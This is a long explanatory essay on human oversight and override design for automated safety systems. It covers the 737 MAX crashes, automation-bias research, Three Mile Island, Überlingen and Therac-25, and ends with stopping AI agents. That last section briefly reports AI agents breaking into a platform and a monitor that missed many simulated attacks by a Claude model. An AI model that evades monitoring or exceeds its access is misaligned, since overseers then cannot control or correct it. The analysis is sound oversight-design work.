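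Standards have begun to cover operators' need to see what the automation did and why. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a position paper without experiments, cites a 2024 ISO/IEC specification on controllable AI systems that emphasises observability and the transfer of control. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that infrastructure operators should accept more autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

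### Three kinds of opacity

People call automation opaque for three different reasons, and each has its own remedy.

| Kind of opacity | On the reactor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed function | Nobody told the operators that the controller can open the quench valve | Manuals and training |
| Hidden state | They know about the function, but the screen doesn't show that it is active or which thermometer it is using | A better display |
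| Unreadable reasoning | A learned detector outputs 0.93, and not even its developers can say why | A simpler model, or independent evidence that operators can check |

Of the reasons operators may not understand what automation did, only unreadable reasoning is specific to learned models, and it gets most of the attention in discussions of AI. But the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved a rule that an engineer could explain in two sentences.

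### A nose-down command from one sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle passed a limit, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

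The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so a sensor that read too high could cause repeated spurious trips. The same false reading also corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays on that side and set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, and nobody noticed. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker went off at take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain then disconnected the trim motor with two cutout switches, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest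 of the flight. The captain's written report mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or the runaway trim.

A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, followed by warnings that the left and right instruments disagreed on airspeed and altitude. The first officer was unsure which instruments to trust, so he asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

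When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for a while, then retracted them. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs over the next six minutes.

The captain kept the aircraft up by trimming back after each MCAS activation. Meanwhile the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he began reading more than three minutes after the captain first asked for it. That checklist dealt with a symptom of the faulty sensor, but the crew needed the runaway stabiliser checklist to stop MCAS. Controllers interrupted with eight heading changes, because the crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency.

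About a minute before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer made only brief trim inputs, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds (about 47 kg). The aircraft hit the sea 11 minutes after take-off.

The manuals and training didn't cover MCAS, and no display showed that it was active. MCAS turned the trim wheel beside the pilots, but so did an older automatic function in normal flight. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air hadn't bought. Boeing had discovered the mistake after deliveries began and decided to leave the correction until the next display update. If the message had worked, the previous evening's crew would probably have reported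 it, and the matching maintenance procedure would have led engineers to the sensor.

Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that Indonesian investigators attributed the crash to a combination of design and certification shortcomings, maintenance problems and pilot errors.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. NTSB points out that Boeing had already sent information about MCAS to every 737 MAX operator four months earlier. The US regulator had also ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure, which told pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there.

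Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one's. The stick shaker and the disagreement warnings came on, and then MCAS activated. After its second activation, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them. But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column, and the wheel for trimming by hand is difficult to turn at high speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim briefly worked again, which suggests that somebody had switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

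Investigators still disagree about the cause. The Ethiopian final report, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, gives one probable cause, MCAS acting on a false sensor reading. The American board wanted the crew's handling of the event included too, and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. According to Flightradar24, French investigators also published separate comments, which is unusual. Both main parties had some stake in the outcome, since Boeing is American and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. For a designer, the dispute matters less than the fact that this crew had the information and apparently reached the right switches. Telling operators that a function exists doesn't help enough if they still have to identify it among false warnings and then undo what it has already done.

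### What Boeing assumed about pilots

| Boeing's assumption | What the pilots did |
|---|---|
| They readily recognise unwanted trim | One Lion Air crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the next never identified it |
| They respond within about 3 seconds | The captain of flight 610 pulled the column within 2 seconds but took about 10 to use the trim switches |
| They trim until the column force is gone | The first officer of flight 610 trimmed too briefly |
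| They follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | His crew worked through the airspeed checklist instead |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one | Each incomplete correction left the aircraft further out of trim |

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. The NTSB found that the tests left out the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause. The test pilots therefore had one clear symptom to diagnose, while the airline pilots had several that pointed to different checklists.

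Boeing's mistaken expectation that pilots would cope also affected the hardware, because it led the company to rate a false activation as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. A higher rating would have required a fault-tree analysis, which traces the combinations of failures that could cause an event and might have shown how much depended on one sensor. On 737s, stick shakers had gone off during or shortly after take-off about 25 times in 17 years and 240 million flight hours, mostly because of these sensors. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one or two such events annually.

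The board recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before relying on pilots to handle it, and that displays direct pilots to the most urgent action. NRC's *10th WGDIC Meeting* (2022) reports that the nuclear regulator's staff compared the crash findings with the agency's rules for digital controls and found no significant gaps, though they were assessing their own work.

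### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The new MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can never command more stabilizer movement than pilots can counter with the control column. The "AOA DISAGREE" message now works on every aircraft, and pilots train for these failures in a simulator.

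This is a 2-out-of-2 voting arrangement, which was worse than a single channel for the reactor. It suits MCAS because pilots can fly safely without it, and a false activation can be fatal.

Competing warnings took longer to address, because one bad sensor could still set off the stick shaker. In December 2022, the US Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

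### When operators stop checking

The 737 pilots struggled with automation they didn't understand. People can also make mistakes with automation they have come to trust, because they stop checking other evidence. Researchers call this automation bias. It can lead to omission errors, in which an operator misses a problem the automation didn't flag, and commission errors, in which an operator follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

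In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students track a target and watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Half of the students had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention and recommended a response. When the aid failed to prompt them, they missed 41% of the events, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students who had it followed its advice about 65% of the time, although they could see accurate gauges that contradicted it.

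These percentages cover only the occasions when the aid was wrong, so they show the harm from relying on it, not its overall effect. Students with nothing at stake might also check less than professionals. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar results in 1998 with 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots who received a false engine-fire message, which no other instrument supported, shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

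At the reactor, this effect could make harmful events from missed demands four times as frequent. With 2-out-of-3 protection and an operator who has a separate alarm and fails 1 time in 10, missed demands cause 0.000025 harmful events a year. If the operator has come to rely on the automation and fails 41% of the time, as the students did, the rate rises to 0.0001 a year. The students' rate may not apply to a control room, but a designer who counts the operator as an independent backup should assume some loss of vigilance.

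### Better on ordinary days, worse when it fails

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As automation did more, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people performed worse and understood the situation less well when the automation failed. The analysis mainly establishes the direction of these effects, so designers can't use it to predict how much performance they will lose.

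The damage was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. On the reactor, that is the difference between "coolant flow has stopped" and "open the quench valve".

In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Some pilots had a display that reported where the ice was, some had one that told them what to do, and the rest had no aid. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots without an aid, and wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports.

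Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off applies outside the laboratory. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found no sign of it among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested it. Highly trained professionals may well be less affected than students, but the icing study found the problem in pilots, so training doesn't seem to remove it. It seems safest to assume that the trade-off exists and to show operators the evidence along with any recommended action.

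### False alarms and misses

A detector's errors also change how people respond when it is right. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared the effects of false alarms and missed faults. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch a system for faults. Performance suffered more when the aid tended to give false alarms than when it tended to miss faults. Students with either kind of unreliable aid checked the raw readings more when it was silent, but those whose aid gave false alarms also became less willing to act when it sounded.

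In an earlier review of such experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that a diagnostic aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than having none. That rule of thumb doesn't apply well to rare events. On the reactor, even a detector that was right 99.9% of the time gave mostly false alarms.

Real controllers sometimes cope better than this suggests. Wickens and colleagues examined 495 automatic warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at American air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond and did not ignore more of the real ones. They could see the aircraft on their own screens and had often acted before the warning sounded. A reactor operator who can see the coolant flow should also tolerate a detector's false alarms better than one who sees only the alarm. Even so, CISA warns that alarm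 errors from AI add to operators' mental load and may lead to further mistakes.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

A learned detector could come with an explanation, such as the readings that most affected its score or its confidence level. Experiments on whether such explanations help have mixed results, partly because many measure trust instead of decisions.

Perhaps the most relevant positive result comes from a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, because it involved a neural network and a safety decision. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that detected ice and advised them how to respond. Half were told only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse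 their first response if it wasn't working.

In a 2024 study by Monica Tatasciore, Luke Strickland and Shayne Loft, participants decided whether to accept automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Showing them more of the reasoning behind the advice made their decisions faster and more accurate, and raised their trust. Adding a label that the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. Participants relied on the advice less when confidence was low, but they rejected more good advice as well as more bad.

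The two studies may be compatible, because the pilots could watch the confidence change and correct their response, while the later participants made a single choice based on a two-word label. An operator who has just watched the quench valve open is in a situation more like the pilots', provided the screen keeps updating.

The timing of decision support may matter as much as its content. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose where to divert an aircraft. Some support gave them a finished recommendation, and some helped them follow relevant information as the situation developed. Pilots decided faster when they had both, and the continuous support helped them consider matters the system didn't cover.

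Explanations can also change how much people trust a system when its performance hasn't changed. In a simulated driving study of 232 people by Robert Kaufman and colleagues (2024), wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of a self-driving car's ability even though the car drove identically. The study measured only opinions, not whether anyone would have taken over at a better moment. A fluent explanation might also lead people to overrate a car that drives badly. In a 2025 review of 35 studies, Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti warn that complicated or misleading explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

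The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined 106 experiments in 2024. They found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. Few of the experiments resembled a control room, but they give no reason to expect explanations to make up for a poor detector.

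On balance, explanations sometimes improve decisions as well as trust, mainly when people can check them against what is actually happening and still have time to change their response. A live reading of coolant flow meets these conditions, but a ranking of a neural network's inputs usually doesn't. CISA's guidance leaves open whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

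### A display for the quench valve

Suppose the reactor has 2-out-of-3 protection with a fixed limit of 171 °C, plus a learned detector that can only raise an alarm. A display based on these findings might contain the following.

| What to show | On the reactor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The action and what triggered it | "Quench opened automatically at 03:12. Two of three thermometers above 171 °C." | No display showed that MCAS was active |
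| The raw evidence, with disagreements marked | "173, 172 and 150 °C. Thermometer 3 disagrees. Coolant flow: zero." | The missing "AOA DISAGREE" message |
| One main message, with related alarms grouped under it | "COOLING LOST" above the pump, flow and temperature alarms | Competing alerts sent pilots to the wrong checklist |
| What happens next | "Valve stays open until someone resets it." | MCAS restarted after five seconds without warning |
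| The measured result beside the expected one | "Valve position: open. Temperature should stop rising by 03:15." | The light at Three Mile Island showed only the command |
| How to stop it, and why that may be a mistake | The control, with "About 19 in 20 automatic quenches follow a real loss of cooling." | People need to know how far to trust the system |
| The detector's warning in usable terms | "Possible cooling fault, about 1 in 3,300. Check coolant flow." | A raw score of 0.93 looks like near certainty |
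| Whether the detector is working | "Detector offline since 02:40. Watch flow and temperature." | People with an aid miss what it doesn't flag |
| What people have done since the trip | "03:13: operator stopped the feed." | The captain of flight 610 handed over without describing his trimming |

The expected time comes from the earlier temperature budget. The valve takes half a minute to open, and the cold liquid then allows another 5 °C of heating at 2.5 °C a minute, so the temperature should stop rising within about two and a half minutes. If it is still climbing at 03:15, the operator knows that the quench has failed or that something else is heating the reactor. The figure of 19 in 20 comes from comparing about 0.2 real quenches a year with 0.01 spurious ones, and it would fall to 2 in 3 with a single channel.

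Nine items are too many for someone to read in a crisis. The main message, the raw readings and the temperature trend should stay in view, with the control for stopping the quench always in the same place. Operators can open the rest in one step, but any disagreement between sensors should automatically move to the top of the screen.

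## Deciding who may override, and how

The quench valve's display includes a control for stopping the quench. Whether operators should be free to use it depends on how often they stop needed quenches as well as unneeded ones.

### The four outcomes

An automated action can be right or wrong, and the operator can override it or let it run. Suppose that a safety response is wrong in 2% of its activations, and that operators override 80% of the wrong actions and 10% of the right ones. These are invented figures. In 1,000 activations, they give:

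| | Operator lets it run | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Right action (980) | 882: danger averted | 98: danger returns |
| Wrong action (20) | 4: error stands | 16: error corrected |

These operators are eight times as likely to override a wrong action as a right one, but right actions are so much more common that only 16 of their 114 overrides (14%) are justified.

Allowing overrides therefore corrects 16 wrong actions and blocks 98 right ones. It pays only if an uncorrected wrong action does more than 98/16, or about six, times the harm of blocking a right one. In general, overrides pay when

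harm of a wrong action / harm of a blocked right action > (1 − w)f / (wc)

where w is the share of activations that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions that operators override, and f the share of right ones.

By this test, an override is clearly worth having on the 737 MAX's nose-down system, because the system's false activations were far more dangerous than its absence. On the reactor, an override would do far more harm than good. With 2-out-of-3 voting, the reactor has about 0.2 real quenches and 0.01 spurious ones a year, and a spurious quench does only 1/200 of the harm of a missed one. If operators stop 1 real quench in 10, they cause 0.02 harmful events a year, as many as the plant would have without an automatic quench. Stopping 80% of the spurious quenches would prevent the equivalent of only 0.00004 harmful events a year. The override would be worth having only if operators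 stopped fewer than 1 real quench in 5,000.

Better displays can change the result, but it matters which mistake they reduce.

| Display | Wrong actions overridden | Right actions overridden | Overrides that are justified | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 14% | 6.1 |
| Makes errors easier to spot | 95% | 10% | 16% | 5.2 |
| Makes right actions easier to recognise | 80% | 2% | 45% | 1.2 |
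| Does both | 95% | 2% | 49% | 1.0 |

Most of the gain comes from reassuring operators when the machine is right. On the reactor, that means showing the loss of coolant flow next to the message that the quench has opened.

Making the automation more reliable weakens the case for overrides. If it is wrong in only 0.2% of activations and operators behave as before, the required ratio rises to 62. However, this calculation slightly understates the value of operator overrides, because operators may notice the most dangerous errors first, and someone who blocks a correct action may realise the mistake in time to restart it.

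### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode a correct automatic response. Cooling water was escaping through a relief valve that had stuck open, but a panel light had led the operators to think it was closed. Two minutes into the accident, as the pressure dropped, two large pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

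The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the cooling system's pressure. They had learned to keep that level within limits, because a system full of water has no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. The level was rising, so they concluded there was too much water and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But water was leaving through the valve at the top of the tank, and the core was running short of water.

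The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* concludes that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps. Instead, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on around 90% of the fuel rods.

The Three Mile Island crew repeated a mistake that operators at another plant had already made. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators also interfered with the injection pumps. The consequences were minor because the plant was running at only 9% power and someone shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator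 told other plants what operators should do. A second operator would probably not have helped at Three Mile Island, since both would have learned the same rule about the water level.

The accident is also an argument for keeping people involved. The automatic relief valve had failed, and the leak stopped only when someone closed a separate block valve by hand. Closing that valve added protection, while cutting back the pumps removed it. A designer can set separate permissions for these two kinds of action, letting operators start a safety response freely but restricting who may stop one.

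American regulators did something like this after the accident. They told operators of similar plants to keep the injection pumps running until the cooling water was at least 50 °F below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but only on evidence that the core had enough cooling.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft from their radio transponders. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

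On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone while his colleague rested. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the climb advisory, but the crew kept following the controller. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

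The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gives two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The underlying causes it identifies are incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS and the Swiss air navigation company's toleration, for years, of single-controller night shifts.

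The controller didn't know that he was contradicting the TCAS advisories, because his screen didn't show them. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" by radio only 13 seconds before the collision.

Coordination makes an override by only one crew especially dangerous. If the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev, on the same path, would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. It was safe for both crews to follow the advisory, and that night it would have been safer for neither to follow it than for only one. That is a strong reason for a fixed rule rather than case-by-case judgement. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' view that, under the system's philosophy, the only procedure after an advisory is "to follow the generated RA". In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots should follow an advisory even if it conflicts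 with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

### How often pilots follow the advisories

A clear rule doesn't guarantee that pilots will follow it well. TCAS is designed for a pilot who starts to respond within five seconds and soon climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2007) compared this expected response with radar recordings of climb advisories around Boston.

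| Response to an advisory to climb | Share |
|---|---|
| As prompt and strong as TCAS assumes | 13% |
| Right direction, but slower or weaker | 63% |
| Opposite direction | 24% |

Some pilots who went the wrong way may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. The results were preliminary, came from one area and are now almost twenty years old, so they can't show how crews behave today. Still, they are a reason not to assume, when designing a response, that people will carry it out as written. At 1,500 feet a minute, each second of delay means 25 feet less separation. Even the Boeing's crew at Überlingen, who switched off the autopilot within about two seconds, needed another 12 seconds to reach that rate of descent.

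In 2009, Airbus introduced an autopilot mode on the A380 that flies a collision-avoidance advisory by itself, and later offered it on other models. Pilots can still disconnect it. The main change is that the aircraft now follows the advisory if the crew does nothing, whereas previously a pilot who froze when startled would have failed to follow it. The autopilot also avoids the violent manoeuvres of a pilot who overreacts, which can injure passengers or create a conflict with a third aircraft.

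Airliners collide too rarely for accident records to show how many collisions the automatic mode has prevented. Comparing how accurately aircraft with and without the mode follow their advisories would be more informative, provided the comparison included cases where crews disconnected the autopilot.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, stopped when it detected a fault and let the operator resume treatment by pressing P. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that these halts were so frequent and so poorly explained that operators got into the habit of restarting. Six patients received massive overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times, giving the patient another overdose each time.

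Dickerson puts the restarts at dozens or hundreds a day. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, cite a therapist who reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At 40 every working day, a clinic would have about 10,000 halts a year, almost all of them harmless. An operator who always pressed P would be right nearly every time, so training operators to take each halt seriously was unlikely to work for long.

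A person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions can catch real errors if they have separate evidence and few requests, so Dickerson's conclusion that such a role is a design failure is too strong as a general rule. The Therac-25's operators had many requests and no separate evidence. Their screen could show that no dose had been delivered when the patient had received far too much, and the manufacturer had replaced an earlier model's independent hardware interlocks with software.

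The manufacturer eventually changed the machine as well as the instructions. Any dose-related halt now suspended the treatment, so the operator had to re-enter all the settings before continuing. The manufacturer also added a separate hardware shutdown. A halt that can mean serious danger shouldn't have the same one-key restart as a trivial one.

### Designs for an override

An override design has to specify what happens when nobody responds. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a human on the loop, who can interrupt a system that otherwise acts alone, from a human in the loop, whose approval the system needs before acting. They recommend human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure, and full automation for responses too fast for people, such as balancing loads on an electricity grid within milliseconds. For the reactor, this suggests that the system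 should quench without approval but need a person's approval to restart. Requiring approval before a quench would reintroduce the 1 in 10 chance that the operator acts too late.

The usual designs suit different conditions.

| Design | Condition that favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Blocking a right action is far worse than completing a wrong one | A wrong action runs to the end |
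| Delayed override | Better evidence will arrive before a wrong action does much harm | Corrections come late |
| Two-person approval | There are minutes to spare, and the second person has different evidence | Both may believe the same wrong theory |
| Override by force | A person is already steering or braking and can feel the error | An accidental push may count, or a deliberate one may not |
| Override by switch | Faulty automation would keep acting | Protection stays off until someone restores it |
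| Time-limited bypass with logging | Planned testing or repair takes a known part out of service | People extend it or forget it |

IEEE 603, a common American standard for nuclear safety systems, takes the first approach for a limited period. Once a protective action starts, it must run to completion before an operator can deliberately return the equipment to normal.

A delay works best if it ends when a measurement meets a set condition, rather than after a fixed time. Locking the pump controls at Three Mile Island for five minutes would have achieved little, because the operators misunderstood the situation for hours. On the reactor, the stop control could unlock only if coolant was flowing and the operator's separate thermometer read normal. Operators could then override most spurious quenches but very few real ones.

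Two-person approval helps less when the two people influence each other. In the invented case, independent colleagues would both want to block a right action 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and a wrong one 64% of the time, and the harm ratio needed would fall from 6.1 to 0.8. With THERP's formula for high dependence between people, they would block 5.5% of right actions and 72% of wrong ones, and the ratio would fall only to 3.7. A supervisor in another room with separate readings is therefore a better second approver than a colleague at the same desk.

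Letting people override automation by physically working the controls suits a car, where a driver who feels needless braking can press the accelerator. But the effect of the override has to be unambiguous. In 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb. The pilots pushed the nose down by hand, but this didn't disconnect the autopilot, which trimmed the nose further up. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

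A switch is better when the automation will keep acting on bad data. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles, so the flight computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The stall protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet while the crew pulled back on the stick. Technicians on the ground advised the crew, who eventually stopped the protection by switching off part of the air-data system. If a protection can cause a dive, it needs an off switch that the crew can find without outside help.

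### Managing a bypass

Technicians need bypasses because they can't repair a thermometer or test a trip if every false reading opens the quench valve. It is difficult to limit how much protection a bypass removes, and for how long.

If a single channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failure, bypassing it for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, doubles that chance. A monthly two-hour test bypasses the channel for only 24 hours a year, but a technician who forgets to remove a bypass for a week adds 168 hours.

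With 2-out-of-3 voting, the designer must also decide how the logic treats the bypassed channel. If it counts as a vote not to trip, both remaining channels must vote to trip, and the quench fails on 1.9% of demands. If it counts as a vote to trip, either remaining channel is enough, and the failure probability is about 0.1%. The second option is much better, because although it makes spurious quenches more likely, the chance of one during an eight-hour repair is only about 1 in 5,800.

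Forgotten or overly broad bypasses have contributed to major accidents. At Three Mile Island, closed valves, probably left shut after a test, blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, where 167 people died in 1988, staff had switched the fire pumps to manual start to protect divers from the water intakes. They did this whenever divers were in the water, even if no diver was near an intake. After the first explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them.

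A good bypass procedure covers at least these points:

- one named person approves it, and that person isn't under pressure to keep production going
- it covers the smallest possible part of the protection
- something else protects the plant in the meantime, such as an operator watching a separate thermometer
- it expires at a fixed time, and extending it needs a new approval
- the control room display shows it continuously, and each shift confirms it at handover
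- a log records who applied it, why and when it ended

Letting an override expire automatically suits a bypassed sensor, but it could injure a technician whose hands are inside a valve. When an override expires during that kind of work, the system should sound an alarm and call a supervisor, and the technician should confirm that the equipment is clear before anyone restores the protection.

The log is useful even if nobody breaks the rules. If operators bypass the same detector every week, it probably trips falsely too often, and fixing it would do more good than tightening the approvals.

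### Why the manual path needs its own equipment

An operator can rescue a failed automatic response only if the manual controls still work. With fully separate equipment, the reactor's operator catches nine-tenths of the demands that the 2-out-of-3 protection misses, which lowers the failure probability from 0.00124 to 0.000124. But if half of the automatic failures come from something the manual path also uses, such as a stuck valve, the operator can't help with those. The combined figure is then

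0.00062 + 0.00062 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00068

which isn't even twice as good as the automation alone. A red button that sends its signal through the failed controller may look like a backup on the panel and do nothing.

The manual path needs its own sensors, so that the operator can tell when the automatic path has failed, and a separate way to confirm the result. American nuclear policy therefore requires independent displays and controls. The NRC also specifies "system-level actuation", which lets operators start a whole safety function without operating each pump and valve in turn. This saves time and reduces the number of steps where they could make a mistake.

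The separate path should be able to start a quench but not to stop one. Otherwise, the equipment that protects against a failed controller could also be used to disable a working one.

### Stopping an AI agent

Stopping is harder to define for a software agent than for a quench valve. A valve has one position to check, but an agent may have sent instructions to a dozen other systems before anyone intervenes. On the reactor, an agent might raise the feed rate just before an operator shuts the agent down. The feed controller would keep the new rate, and nothing would be left running to lower it.

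The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may mean restricting the agent's network access and cutting its connection to the model that drives it, as well as stopping its process. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also recommends separating agents from their supporting infrastructure and from the services that run the models. With that separation, operators can stop an agent through systems it can't reach.

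A columnist in Gulf News adds the point about instructions already sent. If an agent has passed a payment to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and staff have to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. An emergency stop might therefore follow this order:

1. Stop the agent and any copies or helper agents it has started.
2. Revoke its credentials, and cut its network access and its link to the model.
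3. Hold or cancel its instructions in the systems that received them.
4. Put any physical equipment it controlled into a safe state, or hand it to a fixed controller.
5. Check what it completed, and reverse what can be reversed.
6. Restart it only after a named person has reviewed the cause.

The later steps need preparation and a record of everything the agent did, kept outside its control. The Gulf News column recommends agreeing in advance on who may stop an agent and who may approve its restart, because technical staff know how to disconnect it and business staff know what the interruption will affect.

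Products already cover some of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a kill switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. These options are valuable because staff will hesitate to use a switch that stops the entire business. The vendor claims that a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this needs independent testing.

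OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A monitoring system now pages staff about dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule rightly makes stopping the default when staff are unsure or don't respond. But an agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 180 in half an hour. For severe alerts, it would be safer to pause first and spend the 30 minutes deciding whether to resume, as long as the agent's task can tolerate an interruption. The Next Web (2026) also reports OpenAI's stated aim of fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

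Any such rule depends on noticing the problem. Agents can act faster than people can review their actions, according to earlier guidance from the NCSC and its partners, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Automated monitors help only partly. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so a single run would catch between 23% and 47% on average. OpenAI says that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but a monitor designed after an incident can be expected to detect it.

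Governments may want an override of their own. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security order a model switched off after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in early September 2026, according to The Next Web. Such an order would be much easier to enforce on a company's own servers than on copies of a model that other people run.

### What Article 14 requires

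The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

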